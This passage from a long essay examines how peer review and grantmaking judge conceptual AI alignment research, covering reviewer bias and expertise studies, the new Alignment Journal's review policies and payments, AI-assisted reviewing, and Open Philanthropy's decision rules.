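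The subtraction is imperfect in two ways. Reviewers misread ordinary papers too, so the 23% already includes some mismatched judgements, and subtracting it isolates only the extra ones that conceptual work attracts. Also, if every reviewer misreads a paper in the same way, both committees reject it, which counts as agreement. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by the length of their reference lists, which would be consistent and wrong. They also argue that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may be good because it can stop judges from rejecting the same type of paper every time. A conceptual paper that only one reviewer in ten would appreciate benefits from this variation. *APRES* (2026) found that language models review more consistently than people, so using them would reduce the variation without necessarily reducing the misreading.

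An author's feeling that a rejection was unfair is weak evidence that it was. In 2021 the median NeurIPS author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* cites several studies in which authors thought much better of a review if it recommended acceptance. To show that reviewers rejected a particular paper because they misunderstood it, somebody has to read their reports and find the misreading.

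### Close experts mark harder

In an experiment on medical research, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals on subjects they knew better, contrary to what alignment researchers who blame unfamiliar reviewers for bad scores might expect. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) describe the experiment in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a competition at an American medical school for research ideas about diseases of the hormone system. They received 150 proposals and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 accomplished researchers, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

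A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the experimenters compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. The less the keywords overlapped, the greater the "intellectual distance". After adjusting for how good each proposal seemed to everyone and how generous each evaluator was, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest ones, which is about half the typical variation in scores that remained after the same adjustments. The experimenters assigned proposals at random, so distance must have caused the difference.

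Distant evaluators' scores varied no more than close evaluators' scores, so distance did not simply add noise. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by only the closest experts' scores, a proposal moved about 32 places on average. They think experts notice more problems. One example is the expert who found the gaps in the proof of *Asymptotic Convergence*.

The experimenters also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposal scored 2.7 points below the least novel one. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty raised scores.

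The second finding, that evaluators give very novel proposals lower scores, is weaker because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. It rests on 689 scores of proposals from inside the university, with statistical controls for topic, length and the applicant's record. Boudreau and colleagues believe that evaluators misjudge very new ideas by fitting them into what they already know. They concede that very novel ideas may instead be worse on average, and they could not rule this out because the experiment didn't measure the proposals' true quality.

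How much of this applies to alignment depends on whether "distance" means distance in knowledge or in premises. The evaluators were all medical researchers who presumably wanted better treatments, so they differed in what they knew but hardly at all in what they thought was worth doing. A probability theorist who reviews a MIRI paper may be close to its mathematics and very far from its premises. The experiment suggests that such a reviewer will be hard on the technical work, but it doesn't predict how the reviewer will judge its purpose. Christiano, who was close to MIRI in premises as well as knowledge, tended to be the most optimistic of the technical advisers.

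The novelty result probably transfers better. A proposal to reduce the risk from AI by studying Gödel's theorems combines subjects that reviewers in 2016 had rarely seen together, and Boudreau and colleagues attribute reviewers' errors to extrapolating from familiar work.

### Why insiders are not enough

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers on NIH panels are both better informed about projects in their own area and biased towards them. According to Boudreau and colleagues, the study compared proposals that cited panel members' work with proposals that didn't. The citing proposals were more likely to win, which could reflect favouritism. The panel's decisions about them also followed a citation-based measure of quality more closely, which reflects knowledge of the area.

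Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, so a funder that replaces insiders with impartial outsiders may choose worse projects. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft, said the benefits "tend to dominate". The net gain from using insiders therefore seems positive but small.

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, while Li found that reviewers favoured their own field. The results may differ because the NIH panels Li studied knew who the applicants were and discussed proposals openly, while the medical school evaluators in the other study didn't know the applicants' names or discuss the proposals. A funder who asks an agent foundations researcher about a colleague's work is in a similar position to the NIH. A conference that hides authors' names is more like the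 medical school, but in a field of a few dozen people, reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper.

Insiders give funders useful information, but they also shift scores in a direction that is hard to predict. If two equally good proposals go to experts at the 10th and 90th percentiles of distance from the work, the medical experiment implies that the one reviewed by the closer expert will score about 0.7 points lower. If that expert is also a friend of the applicant, the proposal may score higher. The shift matters less when the same insiders rank several papers within one agenda, because it affects all of them in roughly the same way. It matters more when a funder compares agendas reviewed by different people.

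A field that looks closed may also lose newcomers over the long term. In a research summary by the American Economic Association, Li worries that a student from a minority or a rural institution who sees a "very clubby" field may decide not to enter it. That loss would be especially harmful to a field like agent foundations, whose members already tend to share its premises, because newcomers might question those premises.

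In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that specialists disagreed more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the team had predicted. On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer's score typically differed from the application's average by 0.57 points. This difference was 0.088 points larger, or about 15%, for external experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject than for other reviewers with similar responsibilities. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the experts may have received harder applications. Even so, the study provides no evidence that choosing specialists reduces noise.

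It also shows how little one or two reviews can establish. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects the application itself, at 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews raises it:

reliability of the average of *k* reviews = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one review. If *r* was 0.25 for the external reviews of MIRI's papers, which is a guess, then two reviews together would have had a reliability of 0.40. The theorem-prover paper had only one external review, with a reliability of 0.25. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, Open Philanthropy would have needed nine external reviewers for each paper. It recruited fewer than nine for the whole exercise.

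Letting reviewers ask a language model about unfamiliar papers doesn't seem to change much on average. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some ICML reviewers to policies that either banned or allowed such help, and found almost no difference in scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, and there could still be a benefit for the few papers reviewers find strangest that doesn't show up in an average over all papers.

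### When referees dislike the result

People who know a subject usually have opinions about it. In the 1970s many behaviourist psychologists thought rewards strengthen a child's interest in an activity, while their critics thought a child who gets prizes for doing puzzles will lose interest once the prizes stop. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney made up an experiment on this question and sent a paper reporting it to 75 referees from a behaviourist journal, 67 of whom returned a review.

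Mahoney gave all the referees the same introduction and method. Some saw results that supported the behaviourist view. Others saw the same curves with the graph's labels swapped, so that they supported the view's critics. A third group saw no results.

| Average rating (0 to 6) | Results support behaviourism | Results contradict it | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
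| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an error | 3 of 12 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The manuscript accidentally described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Two other groups of referees read ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured one side or the other, and they mostly recommended rejection in both cases.

Referees can reasonably be more suspicious of a surprising result, because strong earlier evidence against it makes a mistake in the new study more likely. But that doesn't excuse the referees who let the same mistake pass when they liked the conclusion, or justify rating an identical method higher when they agreed with the results.

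Mahoney's groups were small, and the true gap in the method ratings could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.8 points. He also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, and he had no group of critics to test whether the bias reverses. Later research has confirmed part of his finding. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a report that either found a difference between treatments or found none. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, rated its identical methods higher and detected fewer errors in it. However, the trial tested for a preference for positive findings, not for a school of thought. According to the magazine Discover, a later preregistered psychology experiment found a smaller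 effect than earlier studies had, so Mahoney's numbers are probably too large to use as a forecast.

Other kinds of bias also seem minor compared with ordinary differences between judges. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) examined ratings on H1 Connect, a service where experts rate published papers. Gender, country, shared affiliation and journal prestige explained little of the variation in ratings. The study did not test whether judges' theoretical commitments affected their ratings, which is the question for alignment research.

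Mahoney's experiment is still the closest to that question, and it casts some doubt on the idea that an outsider can check a paper's soundness without caring about its premises. Referees who disliked a paper's conclusion marked down its method. A proof leaves less room for this than a psychology experiment, and the external reviewers of MIRI's theorem-prover paper and *Asymptotic Convergence* praised or criticised specific technical work. A prose argument about future AI leaves more room, because a reviewer who finds its conclusion absurd will look for the weak step, and one who already believes it may not. If Mahoney's result holds here, insiders would miss more errors in papers they agree with. This would be only a tendency, since some alignment researchers did criticise Turner's claims about power-seeking.

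### Panels from several disciplines

A funder could try to balance such biases by putting different kinds of expert on the same panel. Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009), in *Fairness as Appropriateness*, interviewed 81 people who had served on such panels in the humanities and social sciences. The panellists thought fairness meant judging each proposal by the standards of its own field. On this view, an economist shouldn't reject a historian's proposal because it contains no statistical test.

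This norm would protect agent foundations from the complaint that it runs no experiments. It works well when a field has settled standards that outsiders can learn, but alignment researchers disagree about what counts as progress, so a panel would first have to choose whose standards to use. If it always used the applicant's standards, no proposal could fail for resting on a bad framework. The interviews also show only what panellists consider fair, not whether the norm leads to better decisions.

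Lamont's interviews suggest that some disciplines do badly on mixed panels for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals. University Affairs' *Peering behind the curtain of peer review* reports that she calls philosophy a "problem discipline" because philosophers don't believe that anyone else can evaluate their work. English, anthropology and political science struggle because their members disagree about what is excellent. Agent foundations has both problems, since MIRI doubted that outsiders could judge its papers without help, and the specialists disagreed about the papers' value.

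Panel discussion may favour sceptics. In the field experiments reported in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators from seven universities scored research projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field made no measurable difference. So one doubter may find it easier to lower three admirers' scores than an alignment specialist who admires a paper would find it to raise three doubters' scores. The same effect may have lowered opinions of MIRI when Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers spent a day discussing it together.

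In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council from 2010 to 2014. They scored each proposal on "interdisciplinary distance", which depends on how it divides among fields and how different those fields are. A proposal split evenly between physics and philosophy would score higher than one split evenly between physics and chemistry. Proposals with higher scores won funding less often, and according to Nature Asia this held regardless of the year, the main field or the number of fields. The data don't establish why, but panels may undervalue such proposals, or good ones may be harder to write.

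A topic's standing can also affect a conference's decision after the referees have scored a paper. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, studied 50,289 ICLR papers. Among ICLR 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by 6 percentage points. Fast-growing topics such as language model agents had an acceptance rate of 32.5% that year, compared with 24.6% for established topics in decline, although the two groups' median scores were almost the same.

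Xu and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether area chairs were correcting for strict or generous reviewers or were following fashion. Either way, a conceptual alignment paper needs more than well-matched referees. Ngo and colleagues' paper reportedly had favourable reviews when a chair first rejected it.

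## Changes to peer review that aim at better-matched judgements

Editors and conference organisers may be able to help reviewers who misread a conceptual alignment paper or mark it down for lacking experiments it never needed, but they can do little about those who understand the paper and still think it worthless. In recent years they have changed how they choose reviewers, what they ask them and how they handle the reports, and one group has founded a journal. Most of these changes are too new to have results. The effects measured so far have usually been on reviewers' knowledge or the quality of their reports. Nobody seems to have tried to measure whether reviewers understood what a paper was for, which is harder.

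### Matching reviewers to papers

The organisers of the first ILIAD proceedings assigned papers to reviewers at random. The proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months, although the organisers thought two months should be the maximum. They also wrote in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that they had found it hard to keep a consistent standard. They were new to the job and had other priorities, so random assignment was probably only one cause of these problems.

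The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio telescope in Chile, also requires astronomers who apply for observing time to review other astronomers' proposals. ALMA introduced an algorithm that inferred each astronomer's expertise from their earlier proposals and looked for the assignments with the best overall fit. Afterwards, the share of reviewers who described themselves as experts on their assigned proposals rose from 45% to 65%.

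That is a large improvement, and few other changes to peer review have a comparable figure. But the figure compares one round with another, without a control group, and relies on reviewers' own reports about themselves. It also doesn't show that ALMA chose better proposals. In the medical experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers closer to a subject gave lower scores, so applicants with better-matched reviewers shouldn't expect higher scores.

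For alignment research, the larger problem is that an algorithm of this kind matches reviewers only by topic. Astronomers mostly agree about why a distant galaxy is worth observing, but reviewers who know the topic of an alignment paper may not agree about why the work matters. Better topic matching in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review would have produced more reports like the one that found gaps in a proof, and probably just as many complaints that MIRI's algorithms were too slow.

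Matching also depends on the pool of reviewers. The organisers of the ILIAD proceedings had about 25 submissions, and if none of the submitters knows a subject, even the best algorithm can only find the least unsuitable of them. The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for theoretical alignment research, describe a different problem for editors who search more widely in their plans for using AI. Many matching tools learn which topics are related from which papers cite each other. If two communities study the same problem under different names and never cite each other, the software will treat their work as unrelated, although each could review the other's papers. A language model trained on both vocabularies might find the connection. The journal's organisers are building a tool based on this idea and have had some encouraging anecdotal reports. Poor suggestions do little harm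 because the editor can ignore them.

A conference assigns all its reviewers at once, and according to the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), its assignments therefore depended on availability and not necessarily on expertise. On 29 October 2026 the journal began accepting papers all year round so that an expert editor can pick expert reviewers for each paper. Its organisers expect better matches, but the change is only a few weeks old.

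### Changing what reviewers have to decide

Venues can also keep reviewers from applying the wrong criteria by giving them different ones. ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions continuously, made a similar change for ordinary papers by dropping the requirement that reviewers find the work important.

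| Venue | What reviewers have to decide |
|---|---|
| ICML main track | Is the paper sound, clear, significant and original? |
| Position-paper tracks | Does it argue well for a view that the field should discuss? |
| TMLR | Does the evidence support the claims, and would some readers be interested? |
| Alignment Journal | Is it correct, does it deepen understanding, and is it the best thing for some alignment researchers to read now? |

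A position-paper track avoids the complaint that an argument has no experiments, because submissions there aren't expected to report any. It would have suited the paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann that a chair reportedly rejected as too speculative. It helps much less with a paper like *Inductive Coherence*, which proves theorems and so belongs in the main track, where a reviewer can still ask what use the theorems are.

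TMLR's criteria suit that paper better. They would have given the 2016 reviewer, who was unimpressed but thought others might feel differently, good reason to accept it. *Asymptotic Convergence* would still, rightly, have failed them until its authors repaired the proof. A reviewer who thinks an AI takeover is absurd can apply both criteria fairly, because they can easily see that some readers are interested in preventing one.

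However, acceptance under these criteria gives funders less information. A funder who sees a paper in TMLR learns that its claims probably hold up and that somebody cares about them, but not whether the agenda deserves money. Nobody appears to have compared how conceptual alignment papers fare at TMLR or in the position-paper tracks with how they fare in a main track, so the case for these criteria is based on reasoning from the rules.

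### A journal for work that fits nowhere else

The Alignment Journal is based on the view that no existing venue serves foundational alignment research well. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, wanted to publish work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a score on a popular benchmark. The journal grew out of the ILIAD conferences and shares a parent organisation with them.

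The Alignment Journal's scope almost reverses the usual preference of conferences. Each paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. According to the journal, this can be a theorem, an impossibility proof or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors also ask for negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalise an idea, where the author can explain the failure. Favoured topics include agent foundations and decision theory.

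The three criteria for acceptance are correctness, insight and value. Correctness covers proofs and arguments, and requires authors to state serious caveats prominently, in the abstract if necessary. Insight means a better principled understanding of intelligent systems, which a synthesis of known ideas can provide. The value criterion is much stricter than TMLR's. A paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now, rather than something that might be useful to someone at some time.

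Editors decline some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers. These include benchmark papers, tests of what a model can do that bring no conceptual advance, reports of findings from inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A paper that does well in ICML's position-paper track could be declined here before any reviewer sees it, and authors of mainly empirical work may now have the complaint that theorists used to make about conferences. Authors can at least know the rule before they submit, whereas they get no such warning of a reviewer's unexplained 2 for significance.

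Whether to accept speculative philosophy was a harder decision. When a reader asked about it, on the grounds that the key questions in alignment lack basic concepts, one of the organisers replied that it was risky for a new technical journal to publish work with less objective criteria. "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning", the organiser wrote, but added that there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered. The published scope includes moral philosophy as a subject to connect with alignment, but the requirement that an argument be precise enough to be wrong probably excludes much of what the reader had in mind. The journal may therefore do least for this kind of work, which most needs a careful reader because outsiders and insiders are most likely to misunderstand each other over it.

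The journal first took submissions by invitation. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. At that time, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. One extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. Another gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers, any of which might be misaligned, can safely approve another AI's actions. The journal had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted for the four papers, and two papers had none. This is normal for newly submitted papers, but there are no decisions to examine yet.

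### Paying reviewers and letting them volunteer

The organisers tried paid reviewing before they had a journal, in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference, held in August 2025. The Alignment Journal later published the rates from those proceedings with a draft schedule of its own.

| | ODYSSEY | Draft for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | $200 if useful | $100 plus $20 a page |
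| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the ordinary rate |
| Early review | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Reviewing cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

Under the draft schedule, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early earns $100 + $400 + $100 = $600. An excellent review of the same paper that arrives two weeks early, by a reviewer who also writes the public abstract, earns 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. The organisers consider $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

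Paying reviewers can give them time to learn an unfamiliar framework. Under this schedule, a reviewer who takes another week to understand why the authors want their theorem loses $100, but gains $500 if the extra week turns an ordinary review into an excellent one. The week is therefore financially worthwhile if it raises the chance of an "excellent" by more than 20 percentage points and the editor can recognise the difference. That is a better balance than a plain reward for speed. *Biology Open*, which pays £220 a manuscript, requires a high-quality review within a set time. The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review* presents the scheme as a way to reduce delay, so its results will provide little evidence about reviewing unfamiliar work.

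The ODYSSEY trial produced about two and a half reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, plus $100 for the abstract. First reports arrived promptly without any speed bonus, but reviewers were slow to answer in the discussions after the conference. That is discouraging because a misreading usually comes to light when the author replies, and someone has to read the reply. The organisers suggested paying for the whole conversation in future. They also noted that the conference deadline may have hurried the first reports, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the payments. At the time, they had not yet sent out the payments or asked participants what they thought of them.

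Once an editor has decided to send a paper out, the journal also lists it publicly with a button for people to volunteer as reviewers. The editor judges volunteers by their expertise, like any other candidate. This could make a large difference for a rare specialism. Suppose 20 people in the world know a paper's background and each has a 10% chance of noticing it and volunteering. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, compared with 8% in the earlier example of a conference that picked four reviewers at random. But the 20 specialists are likely to include the author's friends. The organisers concede that volunteers will differ from an ordinary pool, though they expect less bias than from reviewers whom authors suggest. They will usually invite at most one author-suggested reviewer.

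The plan also lets reviewers put clarifying questions to authors before writing their first report, which may do more against mismatched judgements than the payments. The organisers want to spare reviewers from writing a long report based on a misconception. People are reluctant to retract a judgement they have written down, and an early question lets a reviewer clear up a misunderstanding before there is anything to retract. If reviewers use it, this rule would make routine the kind of exchange that Soares wished he had had sooner with Dewey. The organisers hope such questions will rarely be needed, since they see them as a sign that the paper is unclear.

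### Reviewer abstracts

A decision to accept or reject gives only the outcome of a review that may have taken several experts many hours. The journal therefore publishes each accepted paper with a *reviewer abstract* (now called a review summary), a short public assessment by one of the reviewers. Reviewers for ODYSSEY were asked to write 150 to 500 words on a paper's strengths, weaknesses, implications and relation to earlier work. They had to describe deficiencies explicitly instead of calling something weak, and to avoid an overall verdict so that readers could make up their own minds.

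One published example concerns Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, which proposes the formal definition of a "fair" problem that Yudkowsky and Soares had lacked. It uses the definition to prove that an agent following a theory related to theirs will, under certain conditions, not want to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, thought the definition was perhaps more significant than the proof. He also warned that the formalism was dense, that the theorems needed strong assumptions, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed by the proofs. He thought the framework suited theories like Demski's better than their rivals, which limited its use for choosing between them.

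A review could assess the difficulty of a paper's proofs separately from its contribution to its own field, and state what the reviewer understood the paper's aim to be. Both a logician and a funder could use the separate assessments, which Open Philanthropy's forms tried to provide in 2016 and an acceptance alone can't. Stating the aim would give the author a chance to object if the reviewer had misunderstood it.

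The reviewer writes the abstract only after a paper is accepted, so it cannot help a paper that reviewers misread and rejected. When a paper is rejected, the draft policy lets its authors publish the review conversation if they think it was unfair. Other people could then look for the misreading, but authors will probably publish the exchanges that make the reviewer look worst.

The arrangement also gives authors some power over what reviewers write. They don't have to endorse the abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't get the wording changed, and the editor will try hard to find a compromise. The ODYSSEY organisers had expected quarrels but saw very few, perhaps because the reviewers were fair or because they softened their criticisms. The three available examples aren't enough to tell which, because the organisers chose them to illustrate the idea. Nobody has tested whether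 a reviewer abstract helps readers from outside the field understand a paper.

### AI feedback for reviewers

The largest controlled test of any of these ideas took place at ICLR 2025, and the Alignment Journal's organisers summarise it in their plans. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews before the authors saw them. It looked for vague comments, unprofessional language and criticisms that the paper had already answered, and sent the reviewers private suggestions. About 27% of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, judges preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer comments in the discussion with authors.

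Part of this effect bears on mismatched judgements, because raising a criticism that the paper has already answered is one kind of misreading. But the figures combine this part with the gains in tone and precision, and they cover ordinary machine learning papers. A tool that compares a review with the paper can only point to what the paper contains, which further limits its use for conceptual alignment work. In 2016 such a tool could have pointed a reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* to the paper's example against the standard forecasting method, but not to MIRI's reasons for caring about digits of π, which were mostly elsewhere. Authors who want help from these tools should put their reasons in the paper.

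AAAI went further in its 2026 round and gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review, clearly labelled and without a score. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated these reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews assessed novelty and significance poorly. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation. So the AI did best on soundness, which outsiders to a framework could already judge, and worst on novelty and significance, where outsiders go wrong. Models have improved a lot since that round, and their assessments of significance may not be as weak now. Even so, the significance of an alignment paper depends on some assumption about how advanced AI will arrive, and if many venues used the same model, authors would face the same assumption at all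 of them.

The Alignment Journal's organisers let reviewers use AI as they like. They plan to show reviewers a specialised AI report only after the reviewers submit their own, so that it doesn't frame the discussion. Later they would like to try ICLR-style private feedback, pointing reviewers to passages that answer their objections. With few papers, an editor could check each suggestion before reviewers see it.

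The organisers have looked at two bolder proposals. Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) suggest that the author and the reviewer should each try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other, since it is easier to judge an argument after seeing both sides than to review a paper from scratch. The organisers expect this to work better for factual disputes than for disputes about importance, which often come down to taste that people can't put into words. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) propose releasing each review in two stages. Authors would first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions, and rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper. They would then see the criticisms and the score.

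That is the closest of these proposals to a formal restatement test. It also guards against authors failing a reviewer over an unfavourable verdict, because they would have to judge the reviewer's understanding before they knew the verdict. The organisers found it interesting but decided that the overhead wasn't worthwhile for a new journal, and worried that a reviewer could pass with the help of a language model. The second worry is weaker than it looks, since a reviewer who used a model to learn a paper's purpose would still have learned it. A journal with four papers under review could try the scheme by email.

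### Will sympathetic reviewers be too kind?

A journal for papers that other venues misjudge will attract reviewers who like such papers. They will raise fewer objections based on misunderstandings, but may also overlook weaknesses that an outsider would catch. Mahoney's referees noticed the same error far less often when they agreed with a paper's conclusion. If the journal's reviewers did the same, a funder who took its acceptances as independent confirmation would be worse informed than before.

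The journal addresses this with a mixed board. Its eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, whose paper on optimal estimators divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016; Benjamin Van Roy, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and teaches at Stanford; the philosopher Seth Lazar; and Andrew Saxe, who works on the theory of neural networks in brains and machines. The seven advisers include Christiano, who was the most optimistic of the 2016 technical advisers, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and now also does safety research at OpenAI. Few of them would agree on which agenda is the most promising, but several could judge whether a theorem has substance.

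The board members differ more in discipline than in premises. Most of them work on alignment or AI safety in some form, and Saxe is probably the nearest to an outsider. None of them is there to argue that the whole subject rests on a mistake. A journal about alignment could hardly operate otherwise, but this limits what readers can infer from an acceptance. The value criterion is whether some alignment researchers should read the paper now. Meeting it is evidence that the paper makes progress by the standards of its framework, but not evidence about whether the framework itself is worthwhile.

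The board's variety is also unlikely to catch lenient reviews. One senior editor supervises each paper, usually through an action editor who runs the review, while the full board handles policy, borderline cases and appeals. An author whose paper the reviewers reject unfairly can appeal to all eight editors. But when friendly reviewers let a weak paper through, the author has no reason to complain, and nobody else may notice. The mixed board therefore protects authors against mismatched reviewers better than it protects readers against lenient ones. The organisers could change this with little extra work by having an editor from a different area read a few randomly chosen accepted papers each year.

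Letting reviewers know who wrote each paper is another risk. The organisers think anonymity is hopeless when authors post preprints and AI can guess who wrote the other papers, and they require a public preprint under the authors' names. They are probably right about a field this small, but the NIH panels Li studied also knew who the applicants were, and showed some favouritism.

Still, the early signs of rigour are decent. An anonymous ODYSSEY reviewer described a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as a fairly straightforward though useful extension of known results. Aaronson is a leading complexity theorist who now advises the journal. Herrmann was equally frank about Demski's assumptions. The journal asks for refutations, and publishing them makes it harder to accuse the field of protecting its own researchers. ODYSSEY reviewers received equal payment for positive and negative reviews.

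The organisers have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. None of these would detect leniency, and a lenient journal would also have satisfied authors. The AAAI project's team used a sharper test, inserting single errors into 120 accepted papers and measuring how often a review system found them. The journal could do the same with a few manuscripts, with the consent of authors and reviewers, and send each one both to its usual reviewers and to specialists who know the mathematics but have no interest in alignment. If the usual reviewers found as many of the planted errors as the outsiders did, the charge of leniency would be much weaker, at least for mistakes that can be planted. A doubtful premise about the future of AI is harder to plant, and the two groups might not even agree that it was an error.

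## How funders decide when their evaluators disagree

A funder has a budget and a deadline, so when its evaluators disagree it needs a rule for turning their conflicting opinions into grant amounts. A journal editor whose referees disagree can ask for another round of review. The funder's choice of rule can matter as much as its choice of evaluators.

Suppose five evaluators score two proposals from 1 to 5. All five give proposal A a 3, so it averages 3.0. Proposal B gets 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, perhaps because two evaluators accept its premises and three do not. It averages 2.6.

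| Rule | Does A get money? | Does B get money? |
|---|---|---|
| The average must reach 2.8 | Yes | No |
| At least one evaluator must give a 5 | No | Yes |
| Most evaluators must give at least a 3 | Yes | No |
| No evaluator may give a 1 | Yes | No |

Taking an average also assumes that each extra point adds the same amount of value. If each extra point instead doubles the value, a 1 is worth 1 unit, a 3 is worth 4 and a 5 is worth 16. A's average value is then 4 and B's is 7, so B is the better bet on the same scores. A funder who hopes for a few very large successes among many failures thinks roughly this way.

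A rule that funds any proposal with one champion becomes more lenient as the funder asks more evaluators, unless evaluators have to give something up to champion a proposal. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of championing a mediocre proposal, at least one of five will do so 41% of the time, and at least one of twelve 72% of the time.

### One officer, then a committee

For most of its grants, Open Philanthropy avoided disagreement between evaluators by relying on one person. Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes the process in the funder's early years. A programme officer who knew the field found a possible grant, outlined the case for it and asked senior staff whether they were interested before the applicant put in much work. The officer then settled the details and asked for final approval. Sometimes another colleague questioned the case intensively, but the grant did not need that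 colleague's consent.

By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had turned this trust into a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. Up to 40% could go to grants that had not persuaded them, provided they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could spend the last 10% without meeting either condition, subject to basic checks. An officer with a hypothetical budget of $20 million could give away $2 million without senior staff's agreement, four times what MIRI received in 2016.

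Toner's reason for having few decision-makers applies directly to unfamiliar research. When many people must understand a case, the funder tends to need evidence that is easy to verify, whereas one well-informed officer can act on knowledge that is hard to pass on. The drawback is that the decision then depends heavily on that officer's premises. Dewey understood highly reliable agent design better than almost anyone outside MIRI, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

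Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, observes that most large donors delegate by some mixture of approving projects, trusting people and following a process. Open Philanthropy later moved towards a process for some of its largest grantees, including MIRI. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how staff and trusted outside advisers read the organisations' submissions and met to discuss them. Each member then divided a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the allocations. The committee set MIRI's 2019 and 2020 grants this way.

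Open Philanthropy chose to average its members' proposed allocations, rather than use a majority vote or consensus, to leave room for individual judgement. For example, suppose five members divide $10 million, and one would give a theory group $5 million while the others would give it nothing. The group would get $1 million under averaging but nothing under a majority or consensus rule. Averaging amounts of money also gives a minority view much more influence than averaging scores and applying a cut-off.

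This method also rewards exaggeration. A member who expects the others to vote for nothing can get the group $2 million by assigning it the whole budget. Open Philanthropy kept the committee small and close to its own staff, which probably limited such exaggeration. It published only the combined figure for MIRI in 2019, so outsiders can't tell whether that figure reflected mild support from everyone or strong support from one or two members.

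Open Philanthropy set up the committee as an experiment. It said it had found it hard to decide on the right size for these grants, and thought other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations. It ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two staff teams.

### Votes at the Long-Term Future Fund

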